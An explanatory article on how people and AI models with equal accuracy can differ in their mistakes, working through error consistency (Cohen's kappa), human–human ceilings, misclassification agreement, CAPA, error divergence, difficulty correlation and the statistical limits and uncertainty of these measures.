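# How the mistakes of people and AI models differ when their accuracy is the same

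## What does an accuracy score leave out?

Researchers now give people and artificial intelligence (AI) models many of the same tests, such as naming the object in a photograph, answering exam questions or choosing a diagnosis for a written patient case. They usually compare the two by accuracy, the share of answers each gets right. But a person and a model with the same accuracy can fail on different questions, give different wrong answers and cause different amounts of harm. Psychologists and machine-learning researchers have developed ways to measure these differences, which matter when deciding how far to trust a model or how to divide work between models and people.

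An item is a single test case, such as an image, a question or a patient. Psychologists also call it a trial. Accuracy is the average score over all items, where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. You can't tell from this average which items were answered correctly.

An average score can hide whether people make the same mistakes. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) tested 300 senior medical students in Shandong, China, on a set of 1,737 psychiatry questions, with six students answering each question. It calculated the share of the six who chose the reference answer to each question, then averaged those shares into one number. Suppose that number had been 50%. This could happen if three of the six students got each question right, or if all six got half of the questions right and none got the other half right. The students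 would share a large gap in knowledge only in the second case.

### Two scores of 80

Suppose a person and a model answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right. Their scores do not determine how many questions both of them missed. The number could be anywhere from 0, if the model got right every question the person missed, to 20, if they missed the same questions.

One of those numbers, 4, is about how many misses the person and the model would share if their mistakes were independent, meaning that a miss by the person leaves the odds of a miss by the model unchanged. The model misses a fifth of all the questions, so under independence it should miss about a fifth of the 20 that the person misses.

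| Questions both miss | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Same result (both right or both wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 4 (independent mistakes) | 64 | 16 | 16 | 68 |
| 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Every row of the table has the same two accuracy scores, one for the person and one for the model. In the top row, at least one of them answers each question correctly. In the bottom row, the model cannot correct any of the person's mistakes.

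The last column also shows why raw agreement misleads. A person and a model whose mistakes are independent still get the same result on 68 questions out of 100, because both are usually right. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) calculates the share of items on which two answerers should get the same result by chance as *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *p* and *q* are their accuracies. Here that is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The paper's measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond this share.

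The figure of 4 shared misses is an expected value, and in a real test of this size independent mistakes could easily overlap on anything from one to seven questions. It is also probably too low for two competent answerers, because some items are hard for nearly everyone. A dark photograph or ambiguous wording can lead both to miss the same question, even if they work in quite different ways, and this pushes the number of shared misses above 4.

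Geirhos and colleagues think that looking past accuracy matters most when both the person and the model are close to perfect. If each gets 98 of 100 items right, their four mistakes may fall on four different items, even though the equal scores make it easy to assume that they are doing the same thing.

### Green's molecular psychophysics

The idea of looking at single items comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and in particular from a 1964 paper by the psychologist David Green, *Consistency of auditory detection judgments*. In a standard hearing experiment, the researcher plays a burst of noise and asks the listener whether it contained a faint tone. The researcher usually plays each burst only once and studies the listener's average performance over many bursts. According to *Binaural detection with narrowband and wideband reproducible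 noise maskers* (Evilsizer, Gilkey and colleagues, 2002), Green called this average performance "molar" and contrasted it with a "molecular" level, at which the researcher predicts the response on each trial. He argued that anyone who fully understood how people detect a tone in noise could make such predictions.

Nobody can perfectly predict each response a listener gives, because listeners vary from moment to moment for reasons the experimenter cannot see, and one response can influence the next. Hearing researchers therefore settled on a compromise that Green called "quasi-molecular". They play a small, fixed set of noise recordings many times and average the responses to each recording separately.

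Evilsizer and colleagues asked four students to detect a tone in 25 recordings. They first adjusted the loudness of the tone until each student's overall sensitivity was close to the same target. This left little difference in overall sensitivity, but for every student in every condition, the rate of correct detections differed between recordings by more than chance would produce. These differences were also repeatable, with a correlation of 0.60 to 0.94 between a student's detection rates in the first and second halves of the trials.

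In Wright and Saberi (1999), *Strategies used to detect auditory signals in small sets of random maskers*, four listeners heard two sounds in a row, each a different jumble of ten tones, and had to pick the one that also contained a target tone. When the target was quiet, most listeners' choices depended more on the jumbles than on the target. They favoured certain jumbles, so they did artificially well when the target came with a favoured jumble and artificially badly when it came with the other one. An accuracy score averaged over all trials hides this preference and looks like the result of mediocre hearing.

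According to Geirhos and colleagues, Green also predicted that accuracy would stop being a good criterion for judging models of perception once the models became advanced enough. They apply his idea to image-recognition software, and note that much of the earlier research comparing people with such software was done at the molar level. Some of it compared confusion matrices, which are tables of how often, say, cats get the label "dog". A confusion matrix gives more information than an accuracy score, but it still pools the individual pictures, so a person and a model can have identical tables even if they mistook different cats for dogs.

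### Four differences that equal scores can hide

The overlap in the 80-of-100 example is only about which items are answered wrongly. For example, two pupils can get the same mark in geography when one loses points on rivers and the other on capital cities.

Two test-takers may also give different wrong answers to the same question. If two children look at a photograph of a wolf and one says "husky" while the other says "sofa", both score zero. This difference can't arise on a yes-or-no question, which has only one wrong answer. The more answers a test allows, the more we can learn from a mistake. In the picture tests that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, the person or model had to choose among 16 categories, so there were 15 possible wrong answers for each picture.

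Accuracy also depends on the test conditions. For example, one test-taker might get 90% of sharp photographs right but only 50% of blurred ones, while another gets 80% of both right. If three quarters of the photographs are sharp, both score 80%. If only half are sharp, the first scores 70% and the second still scores 80%. Separate scores for sharp and blurred photographs would show this difference on the first test, but the overall score does not.

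Blur is one kind of image distortion, a deliberate change to a picture that leaves the object in it the same. Researchers also add visual noise, lower the contrast, or replace the photograph with a line drawing or black silhouette. The picture tests above included line drawings and silhouettes, along with images that combine one object's shape with another's surface texture. These pictures are unnatural on purpose, because an artificial stimulus can expose how a system works when ordinary ones do not. Geirhos and colleagues compare them to the plain bars of light that neuroscientists used to discover how cells in the visual system respond.

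For a model, a distorted image often involves a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data the model learned from (its training data) and the data it is tested on. Test data that differ in this way are called out-of-distribution. The term is harder to apply to people, because nobody has a list of everything a person has ever seen. Most adults know silhouettes from road signs, for instance, but a model trained only on colour photographs has not been trained on any. Any comparison of people and models under changed conditions has to account for the fact that the same item can be familiar to one and unfamiliar to the other.

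Finally, mistakes differ in how serious they are. Two pharmacists might each make one mistake a year, but one misspells a street name and the other dispenses ten times the prescribed dose. Accuracy counts each mistake as one error. To count them differently, someone has to judge how much worse the second is.

An answerer's error profile describes which items it gets wrong, what wrong answers it gives, under what conditions it fails and how serious the failures are. The profile does not directly reveal the method behind this behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort, which follow different steps but always produce the same output. Two answerers that work in the same way should make similar mistakes, but different methods can also produce similar mistakes.

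### What "human-level" asserts

Machine-learning researchers originally used benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, to compare how well competing programs did a task, and an average score was good enough for that. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) describes how the same method is now often used to compare general-purpose models with a "human" average. This average, called the human baseline, is the score that a group of people got on the test. When a model's score reaches it, people say the model has achieved human-level performance.

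An announcement that a model has matched human accuracy means only that, on one set of items and under particular conditions, the model's average was about as high as that of one group of people. It doesn't show how the model would compare on other items or with other people, or whether the model and the people got the same items right. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures*, a 2026 conference paper, warns that comparing accuracy alone can create a false impression that people and AI systems process information alike or know the same things. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about decisions: human-level accuracy does not imply that a system decides as humans do.

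Even the modest claim depends heavily on who the people were. The psychiatry test used medical students close to qualifying. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, used skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for building AI agents, had two people attempt each task and let them use an AI coding assistant. All three choices are reasonable for their purpose, but "human-level" means something different in each, and in the last it means the level of a human with access to an AI model.

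A human baseline sometimes combines the answers of many people who each saw only a small part of the test. In one case, each of 1,737 psychiatry questions received six answers from a pool of 300 students, or about 35 answers per student. This makes sensible use of students' time and gives a good average, but it shows much less about any one person's pattern of mistakes.

The conditions of the test matter too. In the picture tests, each image appeared for a fifth of a second. A person who misses a picture shown so briefly may recognise it easily given a moment longer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) describes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a task, and competence, which is what they are able to do. Performance may not reflect competence, because people and machines often take the "same" test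 in different ways.

A 2025 review cited by Romero and colleagues found further faults in published human baselines. Many used small samples or whoever was easy to recruit, some gave people and models different sets of items, and some reported no margin of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, accordingly asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions, and any differences from the test that the model took.

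*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a stricter method. People and systems should get the same tasks, instructions, response format and tools, and the people should be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The results should show what percentage of the sample a system outperforms, rather than how it compares with the average person. This keeps the differences between people that an average hides. But each person's score is still a total over many items, so a system could outperform 99% of the sample and still miss a question that everyone in the sample answered correctly.

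Romero and colleagues want to rate each test item by the share of the world's population that would get it right, so that a score reflects how hard the questions were for people as well as how many a model answered correctly. Since no test has sampled the whole world, they ask a language model to extrapolate from the groups that took each test. Where they had enough demographic detail, they checked the method by extrapolating from subgroups to the full sample, and they report low errors for its best version.

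## How is agreement between two sets of mistakes measured?

Two people or models share some mistakes by chance, so a measure of their agreement has to correct for this. Geirhos and colleagues do so with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic from 1960 that researchers in medicine and the social sciences use to measure how well two raters agree. They apply it to two lists of right and wrong answers and call the result error consistency.

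### Error consistency

Both answerers need to answer the same items, but it's better to shuffle the order for each person because people get tired. If everyone saw the items in the same order, many of them might slip up on the last few, and their mistakes would agree because of tiredness rather than the items themselves.

If the person and the model each get 80 of 100 questions right and have 10 of their 20 mistakes in common, they are both right on 70 questions and both wrong on 10. Their observed agreement is 0.80, because they get the same result on 80 of the 100 questions.

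The expected agreement is the chance figure calculated earlier, 0.68, which comes from the two accuracies:

expected = *p*₁·*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

The person and the model therefore agree on 0.12 more of the questions than chance would produce. The most they could exceed chance by is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Error consistency is the first of these numbers divided by the second:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375

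| Questions both miss | Observed agreement | Observed − expected | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | −0.08 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1 |

Each extra shared mistake raises κ by 0.0625. The model still misses 20 questions in total, so if it misses one more of the questions the person missed, it must also correctly answer one more of the questions the person got right. The person and the model then have the same result on two more questions.

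A negative κ means that the two answerers share fewer mistakes than chance would produce. In this example, κ can't fall below −0.25, because two answerers who are each right on 80 of the 100 questions must both be right on at least 60. If each were right on only 50, κ could fall to −1. Unequal accuracies also lower the highest value κ can reach. With few questions, κ is uncertain.

Dividing by the largest possible excess over chance agreement makes it easier to compare pairs with different accuracies. Two answerers who are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of items by chance, so if they do agree on 82%, their κ is 0. If each is right 80% of the time, the same agreement gives a κ of about 0.44.

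*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that κ has another interpretation when the two accuracies are equal. If the model copies the person's result on some questions and answers the rest independently, with the same accuracy as the person, κ is the share of results it copies. With a κ of 0.375, the model copies 7.5 of the person's 20 misses on average. It answers the other 12.5 questions that the person missed independently and gets a fifth of them wrong, which adds 2.5 shared misses, for a total of 10.

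The model doesn't actually copy anything, but imagining that it does gives a sense of how large a value of κ is. If both answerers are perfect, κ is undefined, because the formula divides by zero and there are no mistakes to compare.

The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading because the formula also counts the questions that both get right. Geirhos and colleagues kept the name because people and image-recognition models often get most questions right, so their few mistakes are the most informative part of the comparison.

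### The human–human ceiling

It's hard to say whether a κ of 0.375 between a person and a model is high without knowing how well people agree with one another. People who take the same test don't all miss the same items. Researchers therefore calculate κ for every pair of people and take the average, which is called the human–human ceiling.

Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, calculated κ for each of the 45 pairs among ten people who had each named the objects in a set of black silhouettes. The average was 0.489. Individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812, so some pairs of people made very similar mistakes while others had little in common beyond chance. On this test, a model with a κ of 0.375 against people would reach about 77% of the 0.489 ceiling.

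Researchers often report a model's agreement with people divided by people's agreement with one another. Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by how closely they resemble the brain, uses this ratio for error consistency. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar ratio for each kind of image distortion.

The ratio is not meaningful when people are only guessing. Their mistakes then agree no more than expected by chance, so the ceiling is about zero, and there's no reason to expect a model to agree with them. The 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues therefore excludes distortions so severe that people's accuracy was no better than chance.

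The comparison may also be unfair, because researchers often score a model against the average of a group of people, which is smoother than any one person's answers and might be easier to match. If so, a ceiling calculated from pairs of individuals would be too low. To check this, Athreya and Malladi compared each of their ten people with the average of the other nine. On that test, the mean κ was 0.487, almost the same as the 0.489 from pairs.

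The ceiling is an average, so a model that behaves like a typical person can score above it. The most typical of the ten people had a κ of 0.616 with the other nine, and a few of the newest models in the study scored between 0.489 and 0.616.

### Comparing the wrong answers

Error consistency only uses whether each answer is right or wrong. If the person and the model miss the same 20 questions, κ is 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes bears for books. Most people would find the first mistake easier to understand.

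One proposed measure, misclassification agreement, is Cohen's kappa applied only to the items that both answerers get wrong. The observed agreement is the share of those items on which both give the same wrong answer. To get the expected agreement, you take each possible answer, multiply the two rates at which the answerers give it on those items, and add up the products.

For example, suppose the 100 questions are photographs of animals, and the 10 that both the person and the model miss show wolves, foxes and bears. The person and the model each answer "dog" for five of these and "cat" for the other five, and their answers match on eight. The observed agreement is 0.8, the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and misclassification agreement is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If their answers had matched on only five, misclassification agreement would be 0. Error consistency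 is 0.375 in both cases.

The measure's main weakness is that it uses little data. Only 10 of the 100 test items count in this example, and two answerers who are each right 98% of the time may never be wrong on the same item. The measure is also uninformative for tests with two options, because two people who are both wrong must give the same answer.

Xu and colleagues compared error consistency (κ) with misclassification agreement on distorted photographs, for pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. Some pairs agreed well on which photographs they missed but not on the wrong answers they gave, mostly when the distortion was strong and both had low accuracy. Other pairs had moderate or high misclassification agreement but very low κ, mostly when both had high accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest caution in interpreting either measure by itself.

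Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, take a different approach and put the answers themselves into κ. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts two answerers as agreeing only if they choose the same option. This changes the observed agreement, and the expected agreement has to change with it. If every question has *m* options, the expected agreement is

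expected = *p*₁·*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

because two independent answerers who are both wrong would choose the same one of the *m* − 1 wrong options only some of the time.

With four options per question, the person and the model in the 80-of-100 example have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If they again miss 10 of the same questions and choose the same wrong option on each, the observed agreement is 0.80 and CAPA is about 0.42. If they choose different wrong options on all 10, the observed agreement is 0.70 and CAPA is about 0.13.

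CAPA can also account for how confident the models are. A language model gives a probability to every option. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the products, then averages these sums over all the questions. In the formula for expected agreement, each model's accuracy is replaced by the average probability it gives to the right option. Goel and colleagues give the example of one model that puts 51% on the first of two options and 49% on the second, and another that does the reverse. The two models' probabilities are almost identical, even though their top choices differ.

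A person normally gives one answer, which counts as a probability of 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The calculations above treat both answerers this way. With these probabilities, CAPA gives the same result as error consistency on questions with two options.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, a model that splits its confidence evenly between two options has an observed agreement of only 0.5 with an exact copy of itself (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). A low CAPA can therefore mean that two models are unsure rather than different.

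CAPA and misclassification agreement also account for chance agreement differently. CAPA treats all the wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so a question with one especially tempting wrong option will raise the score of any two answerers who choose it. Misclassification agreement uses the rates at which the answerers actually give each wrong answer. Using these rates works when the labels mean the same thing throughout a test, as "dog" and "cat" do, but not for an exam in which option B is a different statement in every question.

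Unlike the other three measures, class-level error divergence does not require both answerers to see the same items. Xu and colleagues introduced it in the same 2024 paper as misclassification agreement. It compares how often each answerer makes each kind of mistake, such as calling a wolf a dog, so it works even on old results for which only a confusion matrix survives.

The calculation uses only the wrong answers and handles each true category separately. Suppose that the person misidentifies 10 wolves and calls 8 of them dogs and 2 foxes, while the model misidentifies 10 wolves and calls 2 of them dogs and 8 foxes. The distance between these two distributions is their Jensen–Shannon divergence. To calculate it, you average the two distributions, which gives 50% dogs and 50% foxes here, and then measure how far each one lies from that average:

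divergence = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

*P* and *Q* are the shares of the person's and the model's mistakes that went to each wrong answer, *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and the sums run over the possible answers. The result is 0 if *P* and *Q* are identical and 1 if they have no wrong answer in common. For the wolves it is about 0.28.

In practice, the method first adds half a mistake to the count for every category, so that a category with no mistakes doesn't get a probability of zero. If wolves, dogs and foxes are the only categories, this lowers the divergence to about 0.22. The effect is larger when the counts are small, so two answerers with few mistakes may look more alike than they are.

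The last step is to average over the true categories, giving more weight to those with more mistakes. If two thirds of all the mistakes by the person and the model are on wolves, wolves get two thirds of the weight. The 2024 version used the raw number of mistakes as the weight, so the total grew with the length of the test even if the pattern of mistakes stayed the same. The 2026 paper by Xu and colleagues avoids this by using shares instead. Because the items can differ, the paper also compares people's mistakes across different kinds and strengths of distortion.

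Class-level error divergence can't show whether two answerers get the same items wrong. The person and the model could have a divergence of 0 even if they never misidentified the same wolf.

### Comparing a model with a group

When many people answer the same items, researchers can compare a model's answers with the most common human response to each item. Athreya and Malladi define behavioural agreement as the share of items on which the model gives that response, whether it is right or wrong.

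Suppose the most common human response is right for eight of ten silhouettes. The other two show bears, but the most common response to both is "dog". A model that names all ten correctly has an accuracy of 100% but a behavioural agreement of 80%, because its answers for the bears differ from the most common human response. A model that calls both bears dogs and names the other eight correctly has an accuracy of 80% and a behavioural agreement of 100%.

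Behavioural agreement and accuracy can differ only on items where the most common human response is wrong. An easy test may have few such items, and behavioural agreement is then close to accuracy. Unlike κ, behavioural agreement has no correction for this. It also treats an item on which all ten people agree the same as one on which four say "dog" and the others are split between several animals.

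In one of Athreya and Malladi's tests, people chose which of three objects was least like the other two. A model that always answered "1" would have matched the most common human choice 39% of the time, rather than the 33% expected from random guessing, because that choice was in the first position more often. When people were tested again, they matched the most common choice only about 86% of the time, so scores above that have no clear meaning.

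Another option is to measure difficulty alignment, which is how far the same items are hard for both people and models. An item's difficulty is the share of people, or of models, who get it wrong. For models, it can also be the share of repeated runs of one model that get the item wrong. Researchers rank the items from easy to hard for each group and calculate the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

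For example, suppose that the shares of people who miss five questions are 5%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 80%, and that the shares of model runs that miss them are 0%, 5%, 40%, 20% and 60%. The two orders are the same except that the third and fourth questions swap places. When there are no ties, the usual formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is the number of items. Here it gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlation is high even though the models make fewer mistakes overall, because it depends only on the order. It also says nothing about which wrong answers people and models give.

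The difficulty figures for people are noisy estimates. If six people answer each question, the share who get it wrong can only change in steps of a sixth, and a different six would give somewhat different figures. Even a model that matched people perfectly would therefore have a correlation below 1. This limit is called the noise ceiling.

One way to estimate the ceiling on agreement between models and people is to split the people at random into two halves, calculate the difficulties separately in each half and correlate them. According to Athreya and Malladi, CHART-6, a set of chart-reading tests, compares models with people against this kind of ceiling. Each half has fewer people than the full group, so its difficulty estimates are noisier. Psychologists often correct for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the halves. If the halves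 correlate at 0.6, the formula predicts that two groups of the full size would correlate at 0.75.

A model with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore reach two thirds of the 0.75 agreement between two groups of people. A model whose difficulty figures had no noise could in theory reach about 0.87 (the square root of 0.75), so it matters which of the two numbers a study uses as its ceiling.

Difficulty correlation doesn't suit a single model that answers each question once, because each result is only right or wrong. Error consistency can handle this case if the share of people who get each question right replaces one person's results. Athreya and Malladi show that κ then equals twice the covariance between the model's results and those shares, divided by 1 − expected agreement. The covariance is positive when the model tends to be right on the questions that more people get right.

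The same formula works for one person. In the example where the person and the model each get 80 of 100 questions right and share 10 mistakes, the covariance is the share of questions both get right minus the product of their accuracies, or 0.70 − 0.64 = 0.06. Twice the covariance is 0.12, and 0.12 / 0.32 gives 0.375 again. Averaging κ over individual people instead of using the group's shares changed the result by at most 0.013 for any of the 45 models in the study.

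### What similar mistakes can prove

Geirhos and colleagues developed error consistency to find out whether two answerers use the same strategy, meaning the same method of getting from a question to an answer. If they don't fail on the same items, their strategies probably differ, but failing on the same items doesn't prove that their strategies are the same.

Similar mistakes must have a common cause, but that cause may be the test itself, as when a photograph is too dark for anyone to make out. The answer key can also be wrong. If it lists a wolf as a dog, every person or model that correctly answers "wolf" is marked wrong for the same answer, which raises both error consistency and misclassification agreement. Xu and colleagues compare similar mistakes to two students choosing the same wrong options in an exam, perhaps because they misunderstood the same part of the course or because the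 questions were badly worded.

The claim that a shared strategy requires similar mistakes holds only if "strategy" includes what each person or model knows. Two students who both answer history questions by recalling facts will make different mistakes if they learned different facts. People also vary from moment to moment, so even the same person tested twice wouldn't have a κ of 1.

There is some evidence that similar mistakes go with similar internal processing. In the 2024 paper, Xu and colleagues compared pairs of image-recognition models and found that, within a single set of images, pairs with more similar mistakes generally had more similar patterns of internal activity. The relationship was weaker when they pooled different kinds of distorted images. They could only test this between models because they had no recordings of brain activity.

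| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Error consistency (κ) | Right or wrong for both answerers on the same items, with some mistakes | Which wrong answers they give |
| Misclassification agreement | Both answerers' answers on the same items, with more than two possible answers and enough shared mistakes | Every item that at least one of them gets right |
| Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) | The chosen options, or the probabilities of all options, on the same items | Whether some wrong options are more tempting than others |
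| Class-level error divergence | Counts of each kind of mistake, with the same categories; the items can differ | Whether the mistakes fall on the same items |
| Behavioural agreement | The most common human response to each item | How divided people were, and how much of the agreement is due to chance |
| Difficulty correlation | Many people, and many models or runs, on the same items | Which wrong answers they give, and whether one group makes more mistakes overall |

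## How far can an error consistency score be trusted?

Researchers have used error consistency (κ) more widely than the other measures, so its weaknesses affect many published comparisons of people and models. The correction for chance only partly achieves its aim of making κ comparable between pairs with different accuracies. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that κ corrects for accuracy but still depends on it.

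### Unequal accuracy limits the score

Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right and a person gets 75 right. The person has 25 misses and the model only 5, so the model must be right on at least 20 of the questions the person missed. They can have the same result on at most 80 questions. The expected agreement is 0.95 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.725, so the highest possible κ is

(0.80 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725) ≈ 0.27

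The pair would get this score if the person also made every one of the model's mistakes. The limits for other accuracies can be calculated the same way.

| Person's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Lowest possible κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −1 | 1 |
| 80% | 80% | −0.25 | 1 |
| 40% | 60% | −0.92 | 0.62 |
| 75% | 95% | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 95% | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| 75% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

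κ can reach 1 when two accuracies are equal, but it can span the full range from −1 to 1 only when both are 50%. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) prove in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that if two accuracies differ by *d*, κ can't exceed (1 − *d*)² / (1 + *d*²). For a gap of 20 points the limit is 0.62, which a pair can reach only with accuracies of 40% and 60%. With the same gap, the limit is lower when both accuracies are high.

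These limits affected the picture tests that Geirhos and colleagues analysed. In images that pair one object's shape with another's texture, people named the shape correctly about 78% of the time, and ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition model, did so 18% of the time. The κ between ResNet-50 and people was 0.068, against 0.331 between people. But these accuracies allow a κ of at most about 0.12, so the model scored more than half of the maximum. On line drawings, people were right 87% of the time and ResNet-50 14%, which limits κ to about 0.05, whichever drawings the model got wrong.

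ResNet-50 may still see differently from people, as Geirhos and colleagues conclude. The gap in accuracy is already evidence of that, and a low κ adds little to it.

The limit on κ also applies to models that are more accurate than people. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest κ that any model could have with the people in model-vs-human, a 2021 benchmark of distorted images. The highest possible value is 0.674, for a model with an accuracy of 67%, and the maximum falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Comparing κ with 1 can therefore be misleading. *LAION-C* (2025), a newer test of distorted images, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45, notes that the maximum is theoretically 1, and concludes that people and models still behave quite differently. That may be true, but the comparison should be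 with the highest κ that the accuracies allow and with the κ between people.

Researchers could leave out the image sets with the largest accuracy gaps, but Klein and colleagues point out that each model would then be scored on a different selection of images, so the scores could no longer be compared.

### Copying with unequal accuracies

When the accuracies are equal, κ is the share of results that the model would have to copy from the person, answering the rest independently. Klein and colleagues extend this to unequal accuracies. If the person's accuracy is *a*, then

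κ = share copied × 2*a*(1 − *a*) / (1 − expected)

The fraction on the right is 1 when the accuracies are equal. For a person at 75% and a model at 95%, it is 0.375 / 0.275, or about 1.36. At the highest possible κ of 0.27, the model therefore copies a fifth of the person's results. Out of 100 questions, the 20 it copies include about 5 that the person missed. A model with 95% accuracy misses only 5, so it must get the other 80 right.

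The fraction also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose three models, with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%, each copy a fifth of the results of a person with 75% accuracy. Their κ values are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.27. κ ranks the models by accuracy even though they all copy the same amount.

Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time. The fraction is then 1 for every model, so κ equals the share copied. Scores are easier to interpret this way, but a difference in accuracy still limits κ. For example, κ can't exceed 0.10 between a model with 95% accuracy and a person with 50%.

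### How much κ varies by chance

A different set of questions would give a somewhat different κ. Klein and colleagues estimate this uncertainty with the bootstrap. If a person and a model have answered 400 questions, a computer draws 400 questions at random from that set, allowing repeats, and recalculates κ. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Several earlier studies reported κ without an interval.

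To plan future experiments, Klein and colleagues use the copying model to generate artificial answers with a known κ. The intervals are widest when the true κ is 0.5, and even with 400 questions they are about 0.2 wide. This is roughly as large as the difference between people and models in the 2021 benchmark.

Scores from smaller tests are much less precise. In the earlier example, where a person and a model each get 80 of 100 questions right and share 10 misses, κ is 0.375, and the standard formula for large samples gives an interval from about 0.15 to 0.60. With 1,000 questions, the interval would be about 0.14 wide instead of 0.45.

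Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 answers from each person or model and aiming for around 75% accuracy, and no higher than 90%. Psychologists favour a similar level because it keeps people motivated while leaving enough mistakes to study.

High accuracy makes κ less trustworthy because the score then depends on very few items. If a person and a model each get 98 of 100 questions right, κ is −0.02 when they share no misses, 0.49 when they share one and 1 when they share two. A single question can therefore change the result from no agreement to moderate agreement. In simulations with few questions and very high accuracy, κ also tends to be too low, because one answerer sometimes makes no mistakes, which makes κ zero.

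Statisticians have known for decades that κ can be near zero for two raters who agree on almost everything. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for grading AI-generated answers, therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings. AC1 is useful for checking whether two graders give the same marks, but it doesn't suit comparing mistakes, because two answerers who are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes have an AC1 of about 0.53, while their κ is 0.

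### Which results survived a second analysis

Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 benchmark, which compares 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images. They bootstrapped the whole calculation, from the κ of each pair to the final average. People still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people. But every model's interval overlapped with those of the models ranked next to it, so the benchmark can't show which of two neighbouring models is more like people.

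The ranking as a whole was more stable. Klein and colleagues compared the original order of the models with their order in each of 10,000 resamples, and the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.88. τ is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap, so 0.88 means that about 94% of pairs keep their order, not 88% as Klein and colleagues interpret it. The benchmark can distinguish a model near the top from one near the bottom.

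The Brain-Score benchmark uses the same human data. It doesn't store the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues used the copying model to simulate answers that fit the published scores. CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, ranked first, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

### Shared habits can look like shared difficulty

Suppose a test has 50 pictures of wolves and 50 of dogs, and a person and a model both say "dog" when they are unsure. Each misses 20 wolves and no dogs. Even if the wolves one misses are unrelated to the wolves the other misses, they will share 8 misses on average (0.4 × 0.4 × 50), rather than the 4 expected from their accuracies. This gives a κ of 0.25, although they don't tend to find the same wolves difficult.

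Qian and colleagues propose decision variable correlation, a measure that ignores such habits. It draws on signal detection theory, which separates a decision into the evidence an item provides and the cut-off at which that evidence is enough to say "dog". The measure compares only the evidence. Two people or models may respond quite differently to the evidence in each picture even if they have the same cut-off.

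The researchers tested this method on recordings from 100 brain cells in each of two macaque monkeys, made while the monkeys looked at 3,200 images of eight kinds of object. For each pair of categories, such as cars and chairs, they found the weighted sum of the cells' activity that best separates the two. This gives each image a number for how car-like or chair-like that monkey's brain response to it was. They then correlated the two monkeys' numbers across the images, correcting for noise in the recordings, and did the same with the internal activity of 43 image-recognition models.

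The average correlation was 0.57 between the monkeys but 0.29 between a monkey and a model, so brains and models differed even on a measure that doesn't depend on accuracy or cut-offs. Qian and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to turn the same activity into answers. For those answers, κ was 0.22 between the monkeys, 0.13 between monkeys and models, and 0.23 between models.

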